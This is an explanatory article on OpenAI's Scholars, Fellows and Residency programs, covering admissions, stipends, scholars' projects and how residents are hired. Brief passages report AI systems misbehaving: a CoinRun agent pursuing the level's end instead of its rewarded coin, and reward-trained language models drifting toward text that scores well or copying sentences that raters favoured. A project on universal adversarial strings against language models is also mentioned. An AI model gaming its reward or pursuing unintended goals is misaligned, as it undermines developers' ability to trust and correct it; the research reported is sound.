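# OpenAI Scholars and the OpenAI Residency: training programs for new AI researchers

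## Who the Scholars Program admitted and what it gave them

The OpenAI Scholars Program paid people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering to study deep learning full-time, with a mentor, and to publish an open-source project at the end. OpenAI ran it four times between 2018 and 2021, and 32 people finished. In 2022 the company merged it and the Fellows program, a paid apprenticeship for people moving into AI from other fields, into the Residency, a six-month salaried job.

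When the program began, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded it in 2015 to develop AI that would benefit humanity. Much of its work used deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. To train such a network, researchers show it examples, measure its errors with a function called the loss, and adjust the network step by step to reduce the loss. Then they test it on examples they held back. Alethea Power, a scholar in 2020, compared the training examples to classroom teaching and the test examples to pop quizzes, in a talk that Girl Geek X (2022) transcribed.

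Scholars also worked in narrower fields. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding actions that work, for example with points in a video game. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Some scholars later took up alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

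### Why OpenAI started it

Newcomers had few ways into machine learning research. Larissa Schiavo, the program's lead, said in Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018) that people from academic backgrounds had traditionally dominated the field. Schiavo also suggested that people of color were more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a PhD. Large technology companies had started year-long AI residencies, but they too wanted applicants who already knew some machine learning. Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer with five years at Microsoft, applied to these residencies and described in *OpenAI Scholar* (2018) a series of rejections before the Scholars Program accepted her.

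Others tried to get the experience on their own. Christine McLeavey, a classical pianist with a physics degree, studied for about a year before applying to anything. Power, then a software engineer, began saving years in advance to take time off to study. Both told their stories at the Girl Geek X event, where Power remembered being stunned in 2019 when an OpenAI recruiter said a degree in AI was unnecessary.

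In its March 2018 call for applications, OpenAI (2018) argued that advanced AI would benefit everyone only if a wider range of people built it. It hoped that some scholars would join the company, but said the program's purpose was to improve diversity "in the field at large". OpenAI repeated this passage with small changes in all three later calls.

Some evidence supported this worry. Synced pointed to research from MIT and Microsoft on face-recognition software from three companies, which was right only 65 to 80 percent of the time on dark-skinned women and 99.6 percent of the time on light-skinned men. Pamela Mishkin, a scholar in the third cohort, made the connection to hiring in *Getting Started @OpenAI* (2020), where she called examples of the dangers of systems from non-diverse teams "ubiquitous and troubling". The face-recognition figures measure errors in software, though, not the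 make-up of the teams behind it. They support the claim that the problem was real more than the claim that a program for eight people a year would do much about it.

### Money, computing and mentors

| Cohort | Stipend | Total per scholar | Computing credits | Places offered | Applicants | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2018 | $7,500 × 3 months | $22,500 | $25,000 (Amazon) | 6–10 | over 700 | 8 |
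| February–May 2019 | $7,500 × 3 months | $22,500 | $25,000 (Amazon) | 6–10 | 550 | 8 |
| February–June 2020 | $8,500 × 4 months | $34,000 | $25,000 (Microsoft) | 8 | no figure found | 7 |
| October 2020–April 2021 | $10,000 × 6 months | $60,000 | access, no sum stated | 10 | no figure found | 9 |

The monthly stipend rose by a third over the four cohorts, from the equivalent of $90,000 a year to $120,000. The program also doubled in length, so the total per scholar nearly tripled. If every scholar who finished drew the full stipend, OpenAI paid out about $1.14 million, nearly half of it to the last nine. Scholars were not employees. The credits paid for time on a cloud provider's computers, which was useful to learners because training neural networks takes a lot of computing power.

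Each scholar also had a mentor from OpenAI or the wider research community. In 2018 mentors spent at least an hour a week with their scholars by video call, answered questions by chat and email, and helped design the project. OpenAI also provided a shared Slack group and, for those who wanted one, a desk in the San Francisco office. In return OpenAI expected full-time study, a weekly blog post and a finished open-source project.

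The last cohort got two extras: money to attend a machine learning conference and help finding a job in the field. The job help addressed a complaint from the first summer. Rhodes (2018), in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, thought the program was worthwhile but wrote that OpenAI could better prepare scholars for the job market.

OpenAI had more than 700 applicants for eight places in the Scholars Program in 2018, an admission rate of at most 1.1 percent. OpenAI (2019) reported 550 applicants for the second cohort, which puts the rate at about 1.5 percent. It does not appear to have published numbers for later cohorts, so there is no way to tell whether the tougher entry conditions described below discouraged people from applying.

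Nearly everyone who started seems to have finished. All eight scholars did in 2018, and OpenAI (2019) reported that all eight in the next year's cohort did too. In 2020 OpenAI offered eight places but listed seven final projects, and it did not explain the difference. The last cohort had ten places, but OpenAI (2021) counted nine scholars. In OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), Christina Kim, one of the nine, recalled learning alongside "eight other people", so the tenth place was probably empty from the start or soon after.

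### How OpenAI chose

Applicants in 2018 had to belong to an underrepresented group, have the right to work in the United States, and live in a US time zone. The technical requirements were modest. Applicants had to be comfortable programming in Python and understand two articles, one on calculus and one on linear algebra, though OpenAI did not mind if they had to brush up. OpenAI called it a "common myth" that AI work requires a PhD.

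OpenAI chose among qualified applicants based on their technical skills, their self-motivation and communication, and what it called "Impact on you". For fairness, reviewers checked every application against the same criteria. The March call said OpenAI would fill places on a rolling basis, which may have given early applicants an advantage. Afterwards OpenAI wrote that it had picked people with strong technical aptitude, interesting personal stories and a record of starting things themselves. Rhodes similarly advised the next round of applicants to explain what made their stories interesting and to make sure their technical ability came across.

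The criterion "impact on you" fits a diversity program best. Applicants had to show why the grant and mentoring would let them achieve something they otherwise could not, which favors a person with few alternatives over one with a brilliant record and many offers. OpenAI (2018) dropped this criterion when it opened applications for the second cohort that October, listing technical skills first, then self-motivation and community building. The same call added a guaranteed interview for a full-time job at OpenAI.

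That may have been a turn toward recruiting, but the 2020 call did not include the guaranteed interview, and reviewers may still have considered impact without listing it.

OpenAI had made the program remote because many people with families or other obligations could not simply move to the Bay Area, but for 2019 it preferred applicants who could attend in person. The 2020 call does not include this preference, and the last cohort began online while the office was closed.

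### A rising bar

For the 2020 cohort, OpenAI (2019) dropped the two mathematics articles and asked instead for at least two years of software engineering. It also began inviting applications from people who felt they belonged to an underrepresented group it had not listed.

The list of conditions for the last cohort was longer. OpenAI (2020) still asked for two years of software engineering, and added a strong mathematical background, for instance from physics or data science, experience of running an independent project, and knowledge of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. It also wanted applicants to have completed a deep learning course, such as *Practical Deep Learning for Coders* or the *Deep Learning Specialization*, or to be able to complete one before the program started. However, OpenAI now described whom it encouraged to apply rather than who was "eligible".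 Oddly, it still told applicants that they needed no machine learning experience.

It is hard to know how much this changed in practice, because successful applicants had already been doing roughly what the new conditions described. Before her summer in 2018, Rhodes had taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course and *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, from the teaching group fast.ai. In OpenAI's later announcement of the Residency, McLeavey said she had used fast.ai and deeplearning.ai, the company behind the *Deep Learning Specialization*, for her year of self-study. More than 700 people applied for eight places, so an applicant who had only read the two articles probably never had much chance.

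### Who got in, and who could not

Six of the first eight scholars were women, Synced reported, and none was a white man. The group included Holly Grimm, a Navajo painter and software developer, and Sophia Arakelyan, a former ballerina who had become a technology journalist. Most had done technical work before, though they were new to deep learning and OpenAI called them newcomers. Munashe Shumba had been an engineer at Goldman Sachs, worked at Google for several years and just founded an AI company. Arakelyan had already completed machine learning projects.

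Later cohorts were similar in this respect. In *OpenAI Scholars 2019*, mengxinji (2019) introduced herself as a fourth-year doctoral student in resource economics who was also taking a master's in statistics and had research interests in machine learning. In the 2020 cohort, Katarina Slama had a doctorate in neuroscience, and Mishkin started with little or no understanding of deep learning for language. Kim was a self-taught software engineer who had the advantage of several roommates who were researchers at OpenAI.

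Only some of the scholars were pursuing higher degrees. OpenAI did not require a degree in any of its four calls, and in the first three it told applicants outright that they did not need a PhD. But at a later information session that OpenAI (2025) posted, Jacqueline Hehir, who led the Residency, described the Scholars Program as one for people actively pursuing PhDs or other higher degrees.

The program did most for people who could already write software and needed time, money and guidance to move into AI. Rhodes, for example, could take thirteen weeks' leave from Microsoft and live on the stipend. People who had not yet learned to program could not use it, nor could anyone without US work authorization, since OpenAI did not sponsor visas for scholars. In a comment on *OpenAI Scholars Program*, a notice of the last call on the networking site Elpha, a reader asked, with a sad face, whether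 the program was only for the US.

The two-year rule of 2020 also excluded most new graduates. Dolapo Martins, in the first cohort, had recently graduated from the University of Maryland and might well not have met it. The longer, six-month program gave beginners far more time to learn and more money, but in 2018 OpenAI had presented the short commitment as a reason to choose the program over a residency. Leave from a job or from looking after a family is easier to arrange for one summer than for half a year.

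In July 2018 OpenAI promised a case study of the first round. When the cohort finished, it said it would publish the study in the coming months to help other organizations set up similar programs. Searches turn up no published copy, and the later calls for applications do not mention one. Without it, there is no public record of who the 700 applicants were or how reviewers weighed a personal story against a technical record.

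## How scholars learned and what they built

Scholars started by writing their own syllabus. In the first cohort, Rhodes chose natural language processing, while others chose reinforcement learning or a broad survey of deep learning. According to Synced, they worked about 40 hours a week, learning basic skills before developing a project. In 2018 they had thirteen weeks to complete this work.

### Planning around learning or around a project

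Katarina Slama, who came to the 2020 cohort from neuroscience, admired the other scholars' syllabuses, which covered large amounts of course material. Slama considered doing the same, since few jobs leave so much time for study, but chose to start on a project at once and learn whatever it needed by getting stuck and answering the questions that came up. Slama admitted that this might be a mistake and asked readers of the blog what they thought.

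The resulting plan still included plenty of study. Slama set aside mornings for papers and books, afternoons for coding, and evenings for unfinished work. In week one, Slama aimed to train a simple image classifier and explore a public dataset, and by week six, to be trying interpretability tools on a finished model. Someone soon warned Slama not to underestimate the coding. The call for that cohort had asked for two years of software engineering experience, but Slama had no background in the field and agreed with the warning.

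In the first week, for example, Slama was following a tutorial on classifying small images and changed the batch size, which is the number of examples the network sees before each adjustment, from 4 to 64. Performance dropped dramatically. Slama went to OpenAI's kitchen and asked a colleague, who was very interested in batch sizes and recommended a blog post and a paper. Slama's mentor, Johannes Otterbach, then explained why some randomness from small batches can help a network learn. The drop actually came from a typo in Slama's calculation of the test loss. Slama still learned a good deal about batch sizes, and it helped to have colleagues nearby to ask. A scholar working from home would have had to rely more on the Slack group and the weekly call.

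Cathy Yeh, in the same cohort, planned around reinforcement learning, the field of mentor Jerry Tworek. Tworek advised concentrating on two families of methods in the first month. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, while policy gradient methods directly adjust the agent's behavior to make actions that led to reward more likely. Yeh read the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, alongside David Silver's online lectures, and within two weeks was writing a Q-learning program from scratch. Tworek's experience was especially useful for finding bugs and choosing training settings, which textbooks teach less well.

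### From blog posts to demo day

A good mentor did much more than hold the weekly call. In *deephypebot* (2018), her project write-up, Rhodes thanked Natasha Jaques for proofreading blog posts, explaining concepts at a whiteboard, helping her debug, and giving her access to other experts. A friend doing a PhD in bioscience compared Rhodes's summer to a first-year student's lab rotations.

The blog posts were meant to draw other people into the field. OpenAI pointed readers to the first cohort's posts on classifying audio, on attention (a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input) and on deep learning in simple English. Later scholars seem to have posted less often. Mishkin planned to post every two weeks in 2020, and Tyna Eloundou posted about as often on *Tyna <> AI* in early 2021.

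They also wrote about their difficulties. Alethea Power's blog, *Learning Out Loud* (2020), describes how hard it was to concentrate that year, with medical problems and "the world falling apart". Eloundou wrote about thinking about one problem for days without knowing whether it would work, and two weeks later described the resulting design as "anything but simple".

Rhodes spent her summer on a bot that wrote music commentary on Twitter. She began with about 80,000 links to blog posts about popular songs, filtered them to about 20,000 posts, and split these into about 104,500 sentences. Her main network learned to compress a sentence into a short list of numbers and rebuild the sentence from them. Given new numbers and a song's genre, it could produce a new sentence. Rhodes trained another network to pick numbers that tended to produce the flowery style of music blogs. When someone the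 bot followed tweeted about a song, the system wrote several comments to a spreadsheet, and Rhodes chose which to post.

Scholars presented their projects and took questions at a demo day on September 20, 2018, at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The event was open to anyone who signed up.

### What Rhodes would have changed

Rhodes called the program "quite unstructured" and warned future applicants to expect "mild chaos at times". Nearly everyone in her cohort had written an overambitious syllabus, but she thought this did little harm because they could revise their plans as they went. She was more critical of her own work, because she had skipped writing tests for her code, which "felt pretty bad as an engineer", and had no clean test set.

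The missing test set was the more serious problem. Rhodes had worried about having too little data, so she held none of it back early in the summer. By the time she needed a test set, she had worked with all her data too much to use any of it for testing, and she had no time to collect more. She therefore couldn't fairly measure how well the bot wrote about songs it had never encountered. Its Twitter feed wasn't a fair test either, because she had picked the best comments by hand.

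OpenAI gave the last cohort a set curriculum, as well as recruiting support that addressed Rhodes's complaint about the job market. It does not appear to have said whether scholars' criticisms prompted these changes. It also now wanted applicants to take a course first, but that might not have prevented Rhodes's problem with her test set, since she had taken two.

A set curriculum also didn't stop scholars from planning too much. One member of the last cohort set out to study how systems change human values and opinions. The scholar's unsigned post, *Feedback loops in opinion formation* (2021), considers half a dozen research directions, from simulating human culture to game theory. In a note added later, the scholar blamed "scope creep" and reported that the project had shrunk to one of these directions. The scholar also admitted reading too much and doing too little research.

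### How much English helps a model learn German

In a project from April 2021, Christina Kim studied how much pre-training on English helps a language model that must then learn German, Spanish or Chinese. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pre-train it on a huge general collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller collection for a particular purpose.

She took her measure, effective data transferred, from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which had come out two months earlier and covered models trained first on English and then on the programming language Python. Effective data transferred is the extra data that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pre-trained model of the same size. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. They count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model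 reads.

| Language (invented figures) | Tokens used in fine-tuning | Tokens needed from scratch for the same loss | Effective data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinese | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, English pre-training is worth 4,000 tokens of German but only 1,000 of Chinese. Real effects can be far larger. When Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 300,000 characters of Python, pre-training was worth roughly a thousand times that much code.

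They also found a formula that fits well when fine-tuning data is scarce:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. For transfer from English to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making the model ten times larger therefore increases the effective data transferred about 2.4 times. Ten times as much fine-tuning data increases it only about 1.5 times, so pre-training contributes a smaller share of the total as fine-tuning data grows.

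Kim pre-trained six models, with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text. She then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish and Chinese datasets whose sizes spanned six orders of magnitude, and trained matching models from scratch for comparison. Pre-training on English helped most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese. In the comparison she showed, the advantage had disappeared by about 10 million tokens for Chinese and about 100 million for Spanish. As with Python, larger models gained more from pre-training.

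She attributed the ranking to how closely each language is related to English. English and German both descend from Proto-Germanic, Spanish shares most of its alphabet with English, and Chinese does not. That is plausible, but the limitations she listed leave room for other explanations. She used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for every language. It was built for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and needs many more tokens to represent Chinese. Her Chinese text also came from a question-and-answer collection, while the German and Spanish text came from a general crawl of the web. The gap between German and Spanish is therefore better evidence about the effect of language than Chinese's last place is.

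Kim also thought that her largest models could have trained for longer, and that the results probably depended heavily on the learning rate schedule, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model during training. She only had enough time and computing power to try a few settings.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later addressed the same question with a different measure. It relates a model's loss directly to the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning data, because effective data transferred is awkward to express in its equations. Its formula includes a gap that more fine-tuning data can close but more pre-training cannot.

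### Projects closest to safety

Jorge Orbay, in the 2020 cohort, tried to quantify interpretability. Orbay worked with agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes the game as a test of whether agents can apply what they have learned to new situations. A good measure of interpretability would let researchers compare how understandable two agents are without relying on their own impressions.

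CoinRun became a popular subject for this kind of work. *Understanding RL vision* traced which parts of the screen a CoinRun agent used to predict success and identified features in its network that detect objects in the game. In 2021 other researchers found that a CoinRun agent had learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin it was rewarded for collecting, the sort of mistake that interpretability researchers hope to catch. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five kinds of agent on the game and found that those rewarded for curiosity developed more adaptable visual attention.

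Mishkin began with the broader question of how people define and build safe language models. She planned to read about attention and then turn to measures of disinformation and bias, and she suspected that jokes and deliberate falsehoods depart from normal language in similar ways. Her final project, with Alec Radford as mentor, was on universal adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input to cause a model to fail. A universal one, such as a string of words that an attacker could attach to any text, works on many inputs. It is more worrying than a change that works on only one input because an attacker can reuse it.

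Searches turn up no written results from Orbay, Mishkin or Jonathan Ward. Ward's 2021 project was on reward modeling, which means training a model on human judgments to score another model's outputs, so that the scores can guide training. OpenAI included summarization from human feedback among his cohort's topics, and this was probably Ward's.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the method. People choose the better of two summaries, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new summaries, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. OpenAI ran this for a million summaries, with a penalty that kept the language model close to its starting version. Without such a limit, a model can drift toward odd text that still scores well.

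A reward model can only be as good as the judgments it learns from. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the people rating summaries had been asked only to check accuracy, and they preferred sentences copied from the article, so the model learned to copy. OpenAI put much more effort into the quality of its ratings for the later summarization work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) was the first open reproduction of how those summarization results improve with model size, and it lists more than 20 implementation details.

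### Agents that learn by watching

Kamal Ndousse's 2020 project is better documented because it grew into a conference paper. Ndousse asked whether an agent could learn from nearby experts when it isn't rewarded for copying them and they gain nothing by teaching. Jaques, who had mentored Rhodes two years earlier, also mentored Ndousse.

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary agents mostly failed to learn from experts. Suppose an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets a reward only at the goal. It watches an expert open the door but never reaches the goal itself, so its reward is zero. A policy gradient method multiplies each adjustment by the reward the agent went on to collect, so the adjustment is also zero and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

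Their solution was to also train the network to predict what the agent will see next. When a door opens unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong, and the network learns from the error even though the agent has earned no reward. To predict well, the network must also anticipate what the expert will do. The researchers then built a game in which agents had to visit several identical-looking tiles in a certain order. Agents lost points for mistakes, so they could score higher by following an expert than by working out the order alone.

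With both changes, agents learned to follow experts when it was worthwhile, and some outperformed the experts. In new environments with new experts, they adapted better than agents trained alone or trained to imitate. When the researchers alternated between training agents with experts and training them alone, the agents could also use their skills without an expert present. However, these results depended on an environment designed to encourage social learning.

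The method did not improve results in a harder game. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tested it in a game resembling Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as making tools. Agents that could see the expert and had the added prediction task averaged 15.44 achievements, the same as agents that could not see the expert. The expert reached only 15.84, so the agents had little to learn from it. The agents did help each other in another way, because more than 90 percent of the time they used a crafting table that another agent had built.

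### Training a model on its own outputs

In the final post, *OpenAI Scholars Project* (2021), the scholar who had started with human opinions asked what happens when a model learns from data that an earlier version of it produced. The scholar had found almost no literature on the question. The post is unsigned, like the first, and no available record confirms who wrote it.

One experiment used a classifier that separates two kinds of points with a straight line. The author trained it on correctly labeled points, used it to label new ones, trained a new classifier on those, and repeated the process. Each round added a small random error, so the line drifted from its correct position, faster with 10 points per round than with 1,000. Taking just one percent of each round's data from the original source was enough to keep pulling the line back.

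In another experiment, a simple language model chose each word based only on the previous word. The author trained it on Shakespeare and then on its own output for 10,000 rounds, after which it could produce only fixed sentences, such as "Please you see then?" If a pair of words happens not to appear in one round's output, the next model gives that pair a probability of zero, so it can never return. The author pointed out that realistic models give unseen combinations a small probability, so they would probably keep drifting without getting stuck.

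Later experiments showed a similar problem on a larger scale in image generators, whose images lost quality or variety without enough fresh real data in each round. There is less evidence for the original worry that a model's opinions might grow stronger with each round. When researchers repeatedly fine-tuned language models on their own outputs, the models' traits mostly persisted or faded, and only rarely grew stronger.

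### Art, medicine and other subjects

Scholars chose a wide range of subjects, often drawing on what they already knew. OpenAI noted that in 2018 the painter Holly Grimm built a network for attributes of composition in art, and Ifu Aniemeka built one for intuitive physics. According to OpenAI's list of 2019 projects, Elynn Chen worked on medical uses of reinforcement learning, Jonathan Michaux on robots that rarely receive rewards, Yuhao Wan on how much agents should value future rewards, and Nancy Otero on human learning. Janet Brown studied the inner workings of image generators. Fatma Tarlaci taught GPT-2 to answer questions, Edgar Barraza trained small language models to imitate large ones, and Helen Ji analyzed the sentiment of text.

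OpenAI's list of 2020 projects includes Slama's work on predicting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, which followed the plan to use neuroscience data. Power looked for grammar inside GPT-2, Andre Carrera translated English into database queries, and Yeh studied how an agent can tell which earlier action earned a much later reward. In 2021 Eloundou separated the behaviors of several experts in one dataset so that a user could steer a model toward one expert's behavior. Others in that cohort studied ways to split text into pieces and how much computation a model should do when it answers.

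## Why OpenAI replaced both programs with the Residency, and how it works

The Residency resembles the Fellows program more than the Scholars Program. Fellows also spent six months on an OpenAI research team, and the company made clear that it hoped to hire them.

For the round that started in February 2019, fellows spent two months working through a curriculum written by OpenAI's researchers and drafting a research proposal. They spent the other four months carrying out the proposal with a mentor. Applicants needed to have worked on a research project and shown some interest in AI, such as through serious self-study. OpenAI prioritized people who could join full-time afterwards and referred anyone partway through a degree to its internship program. It also asked for "diverse backgrounds", by which it meant fields such as genetics, physics and software engineering.

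Each of the first two classes had six fellows. *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* (Hall, 2018) reports that everyone in the first class had written or contributed to papers, and that OpenAI was hiring "a number of" them. OpenAI hired all six fellows from the second class, whose backgrounds included classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019). It also published part of the fellows' curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course in reinforcement learning. Hart Andrin, who became a resident in 2023 after several years at hedge funds, still recommended the course to applicants in 2024.

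Christine McLeavey (then Christine Payne), a pianist, was a scholar in the summer of 2018, then a fellow, and by 2021 she managed OpenAI's Multimodal team. Her project, MuseNet, generated music for several instruments by repeatedly predicting what came next, much as a language model predicts the next word. In OpenAI's announcement of the Residency, she said that her mentors had a huge influence on MuseNet. Jonathan Ward also moved from the Scholars Program to the Fellows program and then to a job.

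### Why OpenAI merged them

OpenAI announced in 2021 that it would replace both programs with the Residency, starting the following April. It wanted less "curriculum-based learning" and more work on active projects alongside its own staff. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, said the aim was to teach the most important practical skills "in a hands-on way as quickly as possible".

OpenAI also wanted a broader range of candidates. It offered one track for software engineers and another for scientists from other fields, and it promised immigration support, which it had not given scholars. Sam Altman, the chief executive, suggested that a resident might be just out of high school.

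OpenAI said it had made more than 20 full-time hires through the two earlier programs in three years, "representing one in six members of our technical staff". That implies a technical staff of about 120, if all of those hires were still there. The hires include both scholars and fellows, with six from a single Fellows class, so the total doesn't show how likely a scholar was to get a job.

The merger also ended the Scholars program's requirement that participants belong to an underrepresented group. OpenAI invited everyone to apply to the Residency, and its only stated reason for the change was that it wanted more kinds of candidates. It also promised to "make a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups in technology", which could affect who applied but didn't reserve any places. OpenAI did not repeat this promise in its general postings for the 2025 and 2026 rounds.

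Jacqueline Hehir explained the merger at an information session in August 2024, which OpenAI later posted. She mistakenly described the scholars as people pursuing higher degrees, and said that combining them with the fellows, who came from neighboring sciences, gave OpenAI "the best of both worlds". She may have made the mistake because she had joined OpenAI a little less than three years earlier, after the last scholars had finished. She did not mention underrepresented groups, but warned of an "echo chamber" of researchers who had all trained in machine learning.

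People who had taken part seemed to like the new design. Christina Kim, a former scholar who had since mentored a resident, called the Residency "a much better program" in the 2024 talk that OpenAI posted. Scholars ran their own projects, which she found a bit isolating, though she liked having a cohort whose members were all struggling with the same things. Residents usually join a project with other people and can continue it if OpenAI hires them. Brydon Eastman, an applied mathematician who had modeled the spread of breast cancer, said his residency was like graduate school, "if grad school was supportive".

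Both were OpenAI employees at an OpenAI event, and neither had been through both programs. They also didn't mention what outsiders lost. Scholars wrote blog posts and released code that other learners could use, while much of residents' work is secret. When Hehir asked what a residency project was like, Andrin described one that his colleagues had already published.

### Getting in

In 2024 OpenAI usually advertised the Residency in March and October. Hehir told people to wait for a later round if they couldn't start within about 60 to 100 days. Residents cannot be enrolled in a degree during the program, and anyone with an academic post has to take formal leave.

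OpenAI requires no particular education, but it expects strong mathematics and programming skills. Its *Residency 2025* posting, which was open until October 25, 2024, required candidates to be "extremely proficient" programmers and very comfortable with linear algebra, statistics, probability and calculus. Hehir also wanted to see a website, publications or open-source code showing a candidate's work. She said OpenAI had hired professional poker players, who weren't researchers but were good at statistics.

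Candidates take several technical tests over several weeks. Most involve writing code, and some are more mathematical. Eastman said people on the software track got more engineering questions and people on the research tracks got more theory. Interviewers also ask about OpenAI's mission.

Hehir said the technical bar for residents was as high as the one for permanent researchers, but was "a different bar". OpenAI tests applicants on the foundations because its usual interviews would favor people who already know machine learning, which would defeat the program's purpose. Candidates who fail get no individual feedback.

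The program's staff then match candidates with teams. They circulate each candidate's portfolio, and a researcher who wants a resident arranges an interview. Hehir also suggested matches based on people's skills and interests and on which teams had room. OpenAI tells candidates little about its research, even after they sign a confidentiality agreement. Andrin interviewed with a couple of teams and said he couldn't have chosen between them, because he didn't know what any of them did. He was very happy with the team he joined.

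In 2024 OpenAI also advertised residencies on a particular team, Model Behavior, which worked on how the company's models behave, using methods such as training them on human or AI judgments of their answers. Residents might design tests of "creative intelligence", develop ways to produce synthetic training data, or help put new behaviors into the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted applicants familiar with deep learning, large language models and tools such as PyTorch, a demanding requirement for someone moving from another field.

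### Six months on a team

Each resident has a manager and a mentor, and works closely with the mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, beginning with a starter project. Residents have no set curriculum, but they still have to study. Eastman's manager, for example, gave him a huge reading list.

The manager decides whether to offer a permanent job. Eastman thought it helped to have a mentor who didn't make that decision, because residents could ask basic questions, or how close they were to getting hired, without worrying about looking "a little dumber".

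Residents move from the starter project to a main project, which Hehir called "mission-critical", unlike the side projects that interns often get. Mentors sometimes have a project in mind before they choose a resident, and the team may already have been working on it for months. During the main project, the mentor acts more as a coach and doesn't assign daily tasks.

Andrin gave the published paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* as a typical example. In it, a language model writes many solutions to a math problem, and a second model, trained to judge whether each step is correct, picks the solution it rates highest. A resident on such a project might collect the training data, train the second model, find out why the results were unexpected, and try again.

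Plans can change quickly. Eastman remembered deadlines moving forward without warning and promising projects losing importance because someone elsewhere in the company had developed something new. Residents present their work halfway through and again at the end. As a mentor, Kim advised them to share negative results too, because colleagues can't help a person who is "going off in a corner".

At first, residents started together in cohorts. By 2024, OpenAI let them start in any month from January to October. Hehir said the research teams' needs changed too fast for fixed start dates, and that fixed dates also limited the candidates OpenAI could recruit. But new residents no longer have a group starting alongside them, something Kim had valued as a scholar. Andrin had made some of his closest friends in the city through the Residency and gone to New Zealand with them. Hehir said there were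 still 10 to 20 residents at any time.

### Who gets a permanent job

Hehir said in August 2024 that every resident who received a permanent offer had accepted it. This acceptance rate doesn't show the conversion rate, the share of residents who become permanent employees. If 30 people finished the Residency and OpenAI made offers to 15, all of whom accepted, the acceptance rate would be 100 percent but the conversion rate would be 50 percent.

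OpenAI does not appear to have published the conversion rate. Hehir called it "really high" and said the company didn't aim for 100 percent because it was taking calculated risks on people. Eastman remembered "like a 50% survival rate" in his own cohort, but that is one person's recollection of a small group, and later in the same talk one of the speakers described conversion as "quite high". *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, but OpenAI decides who has performed well, so this doesn't help much in estimating the rate.

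Residents do not compete for a limited number of jobs, according to Hehir. Eastman said "the deliverable is the resident", meaning that OpenAI cares less about whether a resident finishes a project than about how capable they are by the end. In his cohort, the people who did not get a job had often spent too long on a mathematically perfect idea before getting any results. Some of them were academics, as he had been.

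### Pay and numbers

OpenAI expected to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024, at a salary of $210,000 a year, or $105,000 for the six months. Lazarus gave the same salary and about the same number in July 2025, but she quoted the 2024 session, so her figures may not have been new. For the next round, OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) posting listed $18,300 a month plus equity, or about $110,000 for six months before the equity. The last scholars received $60,000 for the same length of time.

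At this size, the Residency takes almost as many people in one year as finished the Scholars Program in four cohorts. Thirty residents at the 2024 salary cost about $3.2 million, nearly three times what all the scholars received in stipends. Lazarus still considered them a bargain at a time when Meta was reportedly offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million.

### From scientists to "early builders"

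OpenAI's description of the ideal candidate has changed since 2021.

| | 2021 announcement | Posting for the 2025 round | Posting for the 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Engineers, and scientists with a record of achievement in another field | Researchers outside deep learning, and exceptional software engineers | Builders, hackers and founders; fast-learning engineers and researchers; scientists from nearby fields; self-taught people; competition winners |
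| Interest in AI | People who "don't currently focus on" AI | Self-study preferred | People "obsessed with AI"; self-study preferred |
| Permanent job | A "pathway to a full-time role" | Residents must be available to join | OpenAI may consider "some Residents" |

In 2021 OpenAI mainly wanted accomplished people who had not yet moved into AI. By December 2025 it cared more about how quickly someone was improving, and it gave top priority to builders and early founders. After the 2026 deadline, OpenAI's Residency page described a "growing emphasis on early builders who are already doing meaningful work," according to a copy on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities.

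Hehir gave a possible reason in 2024. She was meeting undergraduates who had access to AI models and even bought their own graphics chips to run experiments, so far more people could get some experience before applying. A program for people who have never worked with AI makes less sense when most good applicants already have some experience. She still advised people whose main research was in AI to apply for permanent jobs.

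OpenAI's wording about those jobs also became more cautious. In the 2025 round it expected residents to become full-time contributors, while for 2026 it said only that it might consider some of them for jobs, depending on performance and business needs. But on the page that Granted AI copied, OpenAI still said it makes offers to residents who perform well, so its practice may not have changed.

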